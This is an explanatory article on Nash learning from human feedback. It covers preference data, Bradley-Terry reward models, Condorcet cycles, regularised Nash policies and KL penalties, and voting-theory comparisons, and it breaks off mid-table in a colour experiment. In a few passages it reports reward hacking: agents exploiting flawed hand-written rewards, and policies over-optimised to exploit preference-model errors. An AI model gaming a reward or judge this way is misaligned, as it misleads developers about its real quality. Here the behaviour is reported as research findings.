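# Learning regularised Nash equilibria from offline data to align models with many parties' preferences

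## Why train a model toward an equilibrium instead of a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores how well the system did, but for many tasks nobody can define a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists failures of hand-written rewards, including agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid a penalty. People can often pick the better of two outputs even when they cannot define a good one, and RLHF uses that ability.

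RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of today's post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly handles style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

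Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the same kind of human comparisons as single-reward RLHF but has a different training target. RLHF uses the comparisons to learn one score for each response, then trains the model to score highly. NLHF trains the model so that its responses are preferred at least as often as those of any rival model it is compared with, which makes the target an equilibrium of a game. The main argument for this change is that when annotators disagree, one score per response may not be able to represent their collective preferences.

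### What a preference dataset contains

Researchers in this field call a language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. To build a preference dataset, developers draw prompts, sample two responses to each, and ask an annotator which one is better. The responses usually come from the model that developers are about to train, or from a stronger commercial one. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write each record as a prompt, two responses and a label of 1 or 0, with nothing that identifies the annotator.

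Lambert gives the example of two chat models that wrote different poems when asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. This request has no single correct answer, unlike a question about a president's name. The label records only which poem the annotator preferred, and both may be poor. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and in many popular datasets the "annotator" is a strong language model.

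The labels in the dataset are samples from a preference function, P(y ≻ y'), which gives the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' on a given prompt. If 70 of every 100 annotators would pick y, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.7. The dataset usually covers very few of the possible pairs of responses.

### The two steps of single-reward RLHF

The first step fits a reward r(x, y), one number for each prompt and response. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that ties preference probabilities to differences in reward:

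P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of log 9, about 2.2, gives nine in ten. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. In practice developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to minimise the following loss, summed over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected:

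−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The second step trains the policy π against the fitted reward:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed model, usually the one produced by instruction fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only reliable for responses that resemble its training data, and a policy that moves far from π_ref can get high scores for responses the annotators would never have endorsed.

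This problem has an exact solution when the policy can take any form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by one unit, the trained policy favours the one with the higher reward by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. When β is small, a small error in the reward can therefore make the policy choose one response almost every time, a danger that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the logged pairs without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same penalty.

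### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose three annotators each rank three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The rankings below reproduce an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLHF.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop. Two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B (annotators 1 and 3), two thirds prefer B to C (2 and 3), and two thirds prefer C to A (1 and 2). Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and no response in it beats both of the others.

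If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a scalar reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference probability of 2/3 corresponds to a reward difference of log 2, so if each preference has that probability, the three differences should add up to 3 log 2, about 2.1. But reward differences around any closed loop add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that no scalar reward fits the preferences if the differences they imply have a non-zero sum around a loop. This rule also applies to preferences that don't form a cycle. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry predicts that nearly 99% prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the model is wrong even though the preferences are not cyclic.

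The fitting procedure still returns a reward. If the dataset covers the three pairs equally, all three answers get the same reward by symmetry, so the second step of RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. For example, a reference policy that answers A 90% of the time and B and C 5% of the time each would stay that way, even though a policy that always answers C would beat it in about 64% of comparisons.

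The fit is worse when the dataset is uneven. If the dataset lacks the pair A and C, the fit ranks A highest and predicts that four in five annotators prefer A to C, when only one in three does. If it lacks A and B instead, B ranks highest. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same observation about a similar cycle. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever Bradley-Terry cannot match the preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which responses the developers sampled.

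How often real preference data contain such cycles is a separate question. Ye and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people's choices can be intransitive, and the roughly 70% accuracy that Bradley-Terry reward models reach in practice. The accuracy figure is weak evidence of cycles, because if annotators split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, even a perfect model would agree with a random annotator only 70% of the time.

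In a more direct experiment, they trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model, which reads both responses together and outputs a probability, from the same base model and the same data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the preference model reached 94.8% accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard test, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. Their chat and safety scores differed by less than two points. The gain may come simply from processing two solutions together, so it does not establish that the data contained cycles, but the results do suggest that dropping the scalar reward loses little accuracy.

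### Games, best responses and equilibria

Game theory provides a training target that exists even when preferences form a cycle. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player that depends on what everyone chooses. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

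In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice can be beaten, and at equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probability. The three responses above have the same structure. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C, but a policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win.

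Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Games whose payoffs always add up to some other fixed total are called constant-sum and behave the same way, since subtracting a constant from each payoff makes the total zero. In a general-sum game, the players' interests can partly overlap. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both do well if each keeps left or if each keeps right. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the drivers have to settle on one.

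### Two policies competing for an annotator's preference

Munos and colleagues apply these ideas to a game in which each strategy is a whole language model. Two policies respond to the same prompt, and a randomly drawn annotator picks the better response. A policy's payoff is its probability of winning, averaged over prompts. If one policy wins 60% of the time, the other wins 40%, so the game is constant-sum. Training aims to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate, and because the two players face the same conditions, both can play that policy at equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, this policy wins at least half the time on average against every alternative, a solution voting theorists have long studied as the maximal lottery. When each player's payoff includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the equilibrium becomes the regularised Nash policy.

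The opponent exists only during training, and developers deploy a single model. Ye and colleagues call the deployed policy the main agent and the opponent the enhancer, because it is meant to expose the main agent's weaknesses.

The opponent also has to be able to adapt. An earlier method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), also optimises preferences directly, but against a fixed opponent. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that this gives no protection against stronger opponents. In the cycle, the best response to an opponent that always answers A is to always answer C, but that policy loses to B.

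NLHF still has to learn the preference function from data. Munos and colleagues fit a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by giving each of these preferences a probability of 2/3. With a finite dataset, its predictions depend on which pairs the developers sampled, because it is less accurate where comparisons are scarce. Unlimited data and a flexible enough model would remove this dependence.

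### Three settings that share the word "offline"

How much that inaccuracy matters depends on what the training procedure may consult, and researchers use "offline" for quite different arrangements.

In offline learning, the learner receives only a set of logged comparisons or rewards. In the offline setting that Ye and colleagues define, the dataset has already been collected and the learner cannot query the source of preferences again. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies the same restriction in a two-player zero-sum game whose payoff can be the win rate between two responses. The learner cannot correct errors caused by gaps in the data, because it cannot get feedback on responses that the log does not cover.

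Developers train a reward or preference model once on the logged data, then freeze it and use it to score the new responses that the policy writes during training. Conventional RLHF works this way, and Munos and colleagues train their summarisation models the same way. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes reward models that are trained offline and supply feedback in an online phase. The new responses add no information about human preferences, so a theorem about learning from fixed data still applies to how accurate the frozen model can be. The policy can also drift toward responses that the frozen model overrates.

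In online learning, annotators, or a model standing in for them, judge the current policy's responses during training, and the system learns from those judgements. This can fill gaps in the data as they appear, but it requires a judge throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which developers generate a batch of responses from the current model before a round of training and mix the resulting pairs with older data. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues use a trained model in place of human labellers. If that model never changes, the setup differs little from using a frozen judge.

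Here, as in learning theory, "offline data" means a fixed set of logged comparisons or rewards to which nobody adds labels. Much of the applied literature uses "offline" differently. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, calls a method online if it trains on samples from the current policy and offline if it trains on fixed samples, as DPO does. By that definition, training on the current policy's samples is online even if a frozen judge scores them.

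### Who the parties are

"Multi-party" is just as ambiguous. In the game that Munos and colleagues propose, the parties are annotators and the two players are policies. One preference function combines the annotators' judgements and sets the payoffs. The cycle above therefore gives a two-player game, although three people supplied the labels. Pooling the judgements preserves how many annotators favour each response in a pair, but not which ones. A policy can reach the equilibrium of the pooled game and still displease the same minority on every prompt.

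Other work trains one model against a population of rival policies, such as its own earlier versions or several differently trained models. The preference function may stay the same, but the wider range of opponents in training changes the chance that an untested rival can still beat the model.

In the most literal meaning, each party has its own preferences and its own policy. Cai and colleagues describe a game with any number of players, each with a separate payoff, and an equilibrium from which no player gains by deviating alone. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) gives an algorithm for this setting that estimates a separate reward for each of m players from one static dataset, then computes a policy for each player such that none can improve its own penalised payoff by switching alone. Such games are usually general-sum, so the guarantee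 of winning at least half of all comparisons does not carry over to them. They may also have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, as in the example of the two drivers.

Cai and colleagues also review a related problem in which people or organisations report their preferences to a developer and may exaggerate them to shift the trained model in their favour. The strategies in that game are the reports themselves. Nash learning finds an equilibrium between policies instead, so computing one from the reports does not ensure that the reports were honest.

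## What is a regularised Nash policy, and what does the KL penalty do to it?

In the game that Munos and colleagues define, a player's payoff depends on how often its responses win and on how far its policy has moved from the reference policy. If player one uses policy π and player two uses π', player one receives

V(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Here P(π ≻ π') is the probability that an annotator prefers player one's response, averaged over prompts. A penalty for player one's distance from the reference policy is subtracted from its payoff, and player two's penalty is added. Player one cannot change player two's penalty, so that term does not affect its choice. Including it keeps the game constant-sum, because the two payoffs then always add up to 1.

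### One equilibrium, shared by both players

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the regularised Nash policy. The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium policy has the best worst-case payoff. Only one policy can have that payoff. If two different policies tied for it, an equal mixture of them would have a win rate halfway between theirs against any fixed opponent, but a KL penalty lower than the average of theirs, because the KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would then have a better worst case than either policy, which is a contradiction. Both players face the same problem, so they share the same policy.

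Without the KL penalty, a game can have many equilibria. For example, if two responses are paraphrases and annotators are indifferent between them, every split of probability between the two is equally good. With the penalty, the equilibrium keeps the reference policy's split.

The equilibrium policy also has a useful formula. Hold the opponent fixed at π'. Each response y then has a definite win rate, P(y ≻ π'), and player one's problem becomes the second step of RLHF with this win rate in place of the learned reward. The exact solution therefore has the same form as before, with the win rate in the exponent. At equilibrium the opponent uses π too, which gives

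π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / β)

The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so the formula doesn't give it directly. An algorithm has to search for a policy that, when inserted on the right-hand side, gives the same policy on the left. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities that a language model outputs. In this form, the equilibrium logits equal the reference logits plus 1/β times the win rates.

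Putting the formula back into the payoff shows how any rival π' fares against the equilibrium policy π*:

V(π', π*) = 1/2 − β · KL(π' ‖ π*)

A rival's payoff falls short of one half by β times its KL divergence from π*. Only π* itself gets the full half.

### A worked cycle

Suppose annotators always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a stronger version of the earlier majority cycle. The reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% of the time each, and β is 0.1. Solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives the following policy.

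| Response | Reference probability | Win rate against the reference | Equilibrium probability | Win rate against the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

As in the earlier cycle, single-reward RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged if the dataset compares each pair equally often. A policy that always answers C would beat the reference policy 85% of the time.

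C gains the most probability because the reference policy mostly answers A, and C beats A. C's probability stays well below 1 because the opponent adapts too. The best response to the reference policy alone would answer C about 80% of the time, but that would make B a strong reply. B's probability therefore rises enough to limit C's, which also makes A more useful, since A beats B.

The exact proportions follow from the formula. B and C start with equal probability, but C's win rate is 0.08 higher, so C ends up more likely by a factor of e^0.81, or about 2.2. C's win rate is 0.22 higher than A's, which multiplies the odds of C over A by almost 9, just enough to cancel A's initial eight-to-one advantage.

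### From large β to small β

The table shows how the equilibrium of the same game changes at other values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. The last column gives the highest win rate that any rival can reach against the equilibrium policy, not counting the penalty.

| β | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 85% |
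| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 51% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

When β is large, both the policy and its opponent stay close to the reference, so the equilibrium is nearly the same as one small step from the reference toward the answers that beat it. At β = 1, B loses probability because it does badly against a policy that mostly answers A. The opponent's departure from the reference affects the equilibrium noticeably only when β is small compared with the differences in win rate. At β = 0.1, the opponent answers C often enough for B to gain probability.

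As β approaches zero, the policy approaches an equilibrium of the unpenalised game, here an equal mixture. If that game has several equilibria, the limit is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy. This is because an unpenalised equilibrium wins at least half its raw comparisons against the regularised policy, yet its penalised payoff against that policy is at most one half. Its penalty must therefore be at least as large, so the regularised policy is never further from the reference than any unpenalised equilibrium is. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) describes the same selection in methods whose reference moves slowly during training. With a uniform reference, these methods select the most random equilibrium. For moving references, this description began as a conjecture, though earlier experiments supported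 it.

The β used for language models can be far below 0.1. One set of experiments in *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) used settings equivalent to a β of roughly 0.0007 to 0.003. These values are less extreme than they look, because the KL divergence adds up over every word of a response. At β = 0.003, the penalty for a total divergence of 30 units is about a tenth of the value of a win.

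### The link to quantal response equilibrium

A regularised Nash policy is closely related to an older idea from economics, the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the formal conditions. Each player's choice probabilities must vary continuously with the actions' payoffs, every action must have a nonzero probability, and higher-payoff actions must have higher probabilities. In the most common version, the logit form, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a temperature.

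With a uniform reference policy, the regularised Nash policy is a logit quantal response equilibrium with temperature β. In a small experiment on a simple counting game, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the equilibrium was close to optimal play at a temperature of 0.03 and noticeably more random at 1.0.

Horwitz and colleagues use the same name when the reference is a language model, which applies it more broadly than the original definition. In the worked cycle, A has a lower win rate than B at equilibrium but twice the probability, because the reference policy gave A a much higher probability to begin with. The original idea also describes the mistakes of imperfect players, whereas in NLHF the developers choose β and the reference policy.

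### What the penalty is for

A unique equilibrium gives training a single target. The penalty also smooths best responses. Without it, the best response to a nearly equal mixture of A, B and C is to give one answer every time, and a tiny change in the mixture can switch that answer to a different one. Policies trained as best responses to each other therefore tend to cycle. With the penalty, a small change in the opponent's policy produces a limited change in the best response, so training can converge.

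The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the responses on which the learned model is most reliable, as it does in single-reward RLHF. There is a separate statistical literature on how far this can replace explicit caution about thin data. Munos and colleagues add that developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe.

The penalty also helps keep the text fluent. A preference model is trained on few comparisons that involve broken or bizarre text, so it may rate such text too highly. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium can change the reference policy's odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy is a million times less likely to write a garbled response than a sensible one, the garbled response stays less likely at equilibrium, however highly the preference model rates it.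 This limit gives far weaker protection at the much smaller values of β in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the KL penalty improves the trained model. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces INPO, a training method for the regularised game, and reports that the model scored worse on alignment benchmarks without the penalty.

### The price of a shifted target

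Unlike the maximal lottery, the regularised Nash policy is not guaranteed to win at least half the time. In the worked cycle at β = 0.1, a policy that always answers C wins 60% of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. Always answering C is still a bad choice in the regularised game, because its KL penalty for moving away from the reference is 0.23, compared with 0.05 for the equilibrium policy, and its payoff is only 0.41.

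The payoffs also limit how badly the policy can lose. Since no rival's payoff exceeds one half, a rival's raw win rate is at most

1/2 + β · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

Any rival that beats π* in more than half of comparisons must therefore be further from the reference policy than π* is. A developer who would never deploy a policy that far from the reference may not mind that it beats π*. But the bound is loose for language models, because a rival whose long responses differ greatly from the reference's can have a very large KL divergence.

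Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the regularised equilibrium can fail to reflect people's true preferences. A stronger penalty makes their algorithm converge faster, but to a point further from the equilibrium of the original game.

This argument is strongest when the preference function is known. Developers have only an estimate of it, and the unpenalised equilibrium of a faulty estimate need not reflect true preferences either. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *RSPO* with a small numerical game in which the learner is given the wrong payoffs. A well-chosen penalty stopped the learner near the equilibrium of the true game, while unpenalised training went past it. But they placed the reference point and the faulty equilibrium on opposite sides of the true one, so a pull toward the reference was bound to help. The example shows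 that a penalty can correct for a faulty preference model, but not how often it does.

### Other penalties

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called the reverse KL. It is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference policy often gives. A chi-squared penalty averages the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's without taking the logarithm, so it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than the reverse KL does.

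Tang and colleagues compared these options in self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. They started from self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), an existing method with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. RSPO adds a penalty of the developer's choice to SPPO's loss. They trained on about 60,000 prompts over three rounds, using a small preference model (0.4 billion parameters) to judge the responses. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. They also used self-BLEU to measure how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are; a lower score means more varied responses.

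These are the results for Mistral-7B after the third round.

| Penalty | Length-corrected win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL together | 35.4% | 0.714 |

More training did not close the gap. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO themselves for nine rounds, its score peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 22.9% in the eighth, while its responses grew to nearly twice their original length. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits errors in the preference model.

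The best penalty depended on the base model. With Llama-3-8B, reverse KL alone raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%, while reverse and forward KL together raised it to 41.8%. Forward KL alone lowered it below the baseline, to about 36.7%, and made responses slightly shorter. With Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL raised the win rate only from 50.5% to 51.8%.

The increase in variety is surprising because reverse KL is generally thought to concentrate a policy on a few responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that a reference model trained on diverse text has many likely responses to a prompt, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward all of them.

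Forward KL also has a theoretical weakness. The regularised game still has a unique equilibrium under it, but the convergence proof for RSPO requires a penalty that curves at least as sharply as the entropy function everywhere. Forward KL is too flat wherever the policy makes a response more likely than the reference does. Adding some reverse KL supplies the missing curvature. The same calculation suggests that the chi-squared penalty is too flat wherever the policy makes a response less likely than the reference does, although Tang and colleagues state that this penalty meets the condition.

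The experiment gives only limited evidence about the penalties themselves. Forward KL and chi-squared are hard to estimate from samples, so Tang and colleagues capped the ratios involved at 10, and a poor result may come from the cap. They also tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each base model, which gave RSPO more chances to do well than SPPO had. The weight matters a good deal, since reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the Mistral result from 35.4% to 32.2%. When a separate reward model graded the responses, the best version of RSPO scored only slightly higher than SPPO (0.719 against 0.716).

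SPPO's Llama model, when trained with a much larger preference model (8 billion parameters), performed about as well as the RSPO model trained with the small one. This helps explain the gains, because it fits the view that the penalty partly makes up for an inaccurate preference model.

### Moving the reference during training

Some researchers want the stability of the penalty without the shift it causes in the equilibrium. One option is to reduce β gradually to zero during training. Another is to keep β fixed and solve the regularised game repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference policy.

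If the procedure stops changing the policy, that policy is an equilibrium of the original game. The solution then equals the reference policy, so the exponential factor in the fixed-point formula must be the same for every response, which means every response has the same win rate against the policy. That rate must be one half, because a policy wins half its comparisons against itself, so no rival that uses those responses can do better.

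In the worked cycle, the policy quickly becomes harder to beat even though β stays at 0.1. The first solution is (0.39, 0.19, 0.42). Using that as the reference gives (0.29, 0.32, 0.39), and using this second solution as the reference gives (0.32, 0.35, 0.33). The best rival's win rate is 85% against the original reference, then 60%, 55% and 51% against the three solutions in turn.

The idea comes from game-playing AI. Regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, periodically resets its reference policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) contrasts it with magnetic mirror descent, which uses a fixed reference. The resets lead to a Nash equilibrium, but with a fixed reference the method is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, which an opponent can still exploit somewhat. *GARIP* (2026) replaces the resets with a running average of the policy's past, which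 also reaches the Nash equilibrium without reducing β.

Liu and colleagues applied the approach to language models with an algorithm called COMAL. They prove that each new policy is at least as close to an equilibrium of the original game as the previous one, for any positive β, and that the policies converge to an equilibrium. The proof assumes that each regularised game is solved exactly and that the original game has an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the starting model can produce. The second assumption is strong for a language model, which can produce many responses that are worse than others in every respect.

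Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on a cycle of three responses, each preferred to the next 80% to 90% of the time. Methods without a penalty circled around the equilibrium, INPO with its fixed reference settled at a different point, and COMAL reached the equilibrium. They then trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 iterations. COMAL followed the same path as INPO for the first 12 iterations and then updated its reference. Its best version beat the best version from that INPO run in 51.3% of comparisons, a very small margin. Liu and colleagues also made the updates more conservative when they changed the reference, so the new reference may not explain all of the difference.

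Wang and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but replace the reference after a set number of steps without waiting for the policy to converge. In their tests, this version clearly outperformed one with a fixed reference.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that staying near the original reference helped. The choice of judge may partly explain the difference. Liu and colleagues used the same preference model to train and grade their policies, so their test could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors, whereas Tang and colleagues trained with a weak preference model and graded with a different one. A moving reference still limits each step, but after enough steps the policy can move far from where the original preference data were collected. This matters less when the preference model is more accurate.

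A moving reference can also be used just to stabilise training. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, found that simple self-play can become unstable when β is small, and their proof that it converges requires β to exceed a threshold. Their method, Nash Prox, keeps the usual penalty toward the fixed reference and adds a second one toward a slowly updated copy of the current policy. The second penalty steadies each step and fades as the copy catches up, so the target is still the regularised Nash policy at the original β. On Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox won 56% of comparisons against a similar method without the second penalty, as judged by a larger model not used in training.

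## How does the result differ from maximising one learned reward?

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, y1 and y2, and annotators prefer y1 with probability p. Nash learning and single-reward RLHF then favour the same response, but by different amounts.

In Nash learning, the policy changes according to how much more often y1 wins than y2 against the policy itself. That gap is always p − 1/2, however often the policy gives each response. In RLHF, the policy changes according to the gap between the two fitted rewards, which under the Bradley-Terry model is logit(p), meaning log(p / (1 − p)). Dividing each gap by β gives the change in the log-odds:

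Nash: log-odds of y1 = reference log-odds + (p − 1/2) / β

RLHF: log-odds of y1 = reference log-odds + logit(p) / β

If the reference policy gives responses y1 and y2 half the time each, β is 0.1, and 60% of annotators prefer y1, then the Nash policy gives y1 about 73% of the time and the RLHF policy gives it about 98% of the time.

Much of this difference comes from the units that β is measured in. In Nash learning, β weighs KL divergence against the probability p of winning, while in RLHF it weighs it against reward, which is measured in log-odds. When p is close to one half, logit(p) is about 4(p − 1/2), so RLHF needs a β about four times as large to give a similar policy. The table adjusts β accordingly and shows the odds of y1 over y2 when the reference policy gives them equal probability.

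| Annotators who prefer y1 | Nash, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.7 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 55 to 1 | 243 to 1 |
| 99% | 134 to 1 | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 147 to 1 | about 32 million to 1 |

The lasting difference is that a win rate cannot exceed 1, whereas a reward difference can grow without limit, so the Nash odds level off at about 148 to 1 even if every annotator prefers y1. This limit can be a drawback if y2 is dangerous and should never appear, although it hardly matters at much smaller values of β.

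The limit helps when data are scarce. If y1 wins all three of a dataset's comparisons for a pair, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, recount that Azar and colleagues criticised RLHF and DPO for this kind of overfitting and created IPO by replacing the log-odds with the plain preference probability.

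A game could also use log-odds as its payoffs. Shi and colleagues show that such a game has the same objective as RLHF if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The cap on the odds therefore comes from using win rates as payoffs, not from having an opponent.

### Pooled RLHF as a Borda count

With three or more responses, the two methods can favour different ones. The Borda rule, a voting method from the eighteenth century, helps explain why. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by exactly this score. When the fit is at its best, each response y satisfies

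average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where z is a response drawn from the same distribution as the comparison data. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate reward for every response, and pairs made of two independent draws from one distribution. If developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives a response beats. Real reward models score many responses with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a linear reward model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

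The Borda score averages over alternatives, so the fitted reward depends on which responses developers sample. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a favourite colour. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red beats green five to nothing, so red gets seven pairwise votes in total, blue six and green two. Pooled RLHF therefore gives red the highest reward.

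Without green, blue would win. Red overtakes blue once green appears in the samples more than half as often as each of the other two colours. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a weak answer with many paraphrases can change which of two better answers gets the higher reward.

### The Nash policy as a maximal lottery

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in majority comparisons, as blue does in the colour example. The maximal lottery, which is the Nash policy without a KL penalty, always gives a Condorcet winner all the probability, because any other policy would lose to that response more than half the time.

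When there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery spreads its probability over several responses. Shi and colleagues characterise these responses using the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. If no pair is exactly tied, the Nash policy gives probability only to responses in this set, and to more than one of them whenever the set has more than one member.

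These properties hold despite many errors in the preference model. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy still finds a Condorcet winner if the model correctly predicts which response in each pair the majority prefers, even if it gets the sizes of those majorities wrong. Restricting the policy to the Smith set also requires P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) to add up to 1, which several preference models in use do not guarantee. Both results are for the game without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy also depends on the sizes of the majorities, as in the two-response formula.

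The maximal lottery is also less sensitive to duplicates. Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the total probability that the lottery gives to that response and its copies, although near-copies can still affect the result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions, which are fairness requirements that no ordinary voting rule can meet in full. The lottery meets only a probabilistic version of one condition, that an irrelevant alternative should not affect the choice between two others. If A and B are the only responses and A beats B, the lottery always selects A, but adding a response C that beats A and loses to B creates a cycle and gives B some probability.

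### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model without instruction tuning. The prompt always asked for a favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours and one simulated person, and recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play method that approximates the maximal lottery.

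| Simulated population | RLHF answers | Self-play answers |
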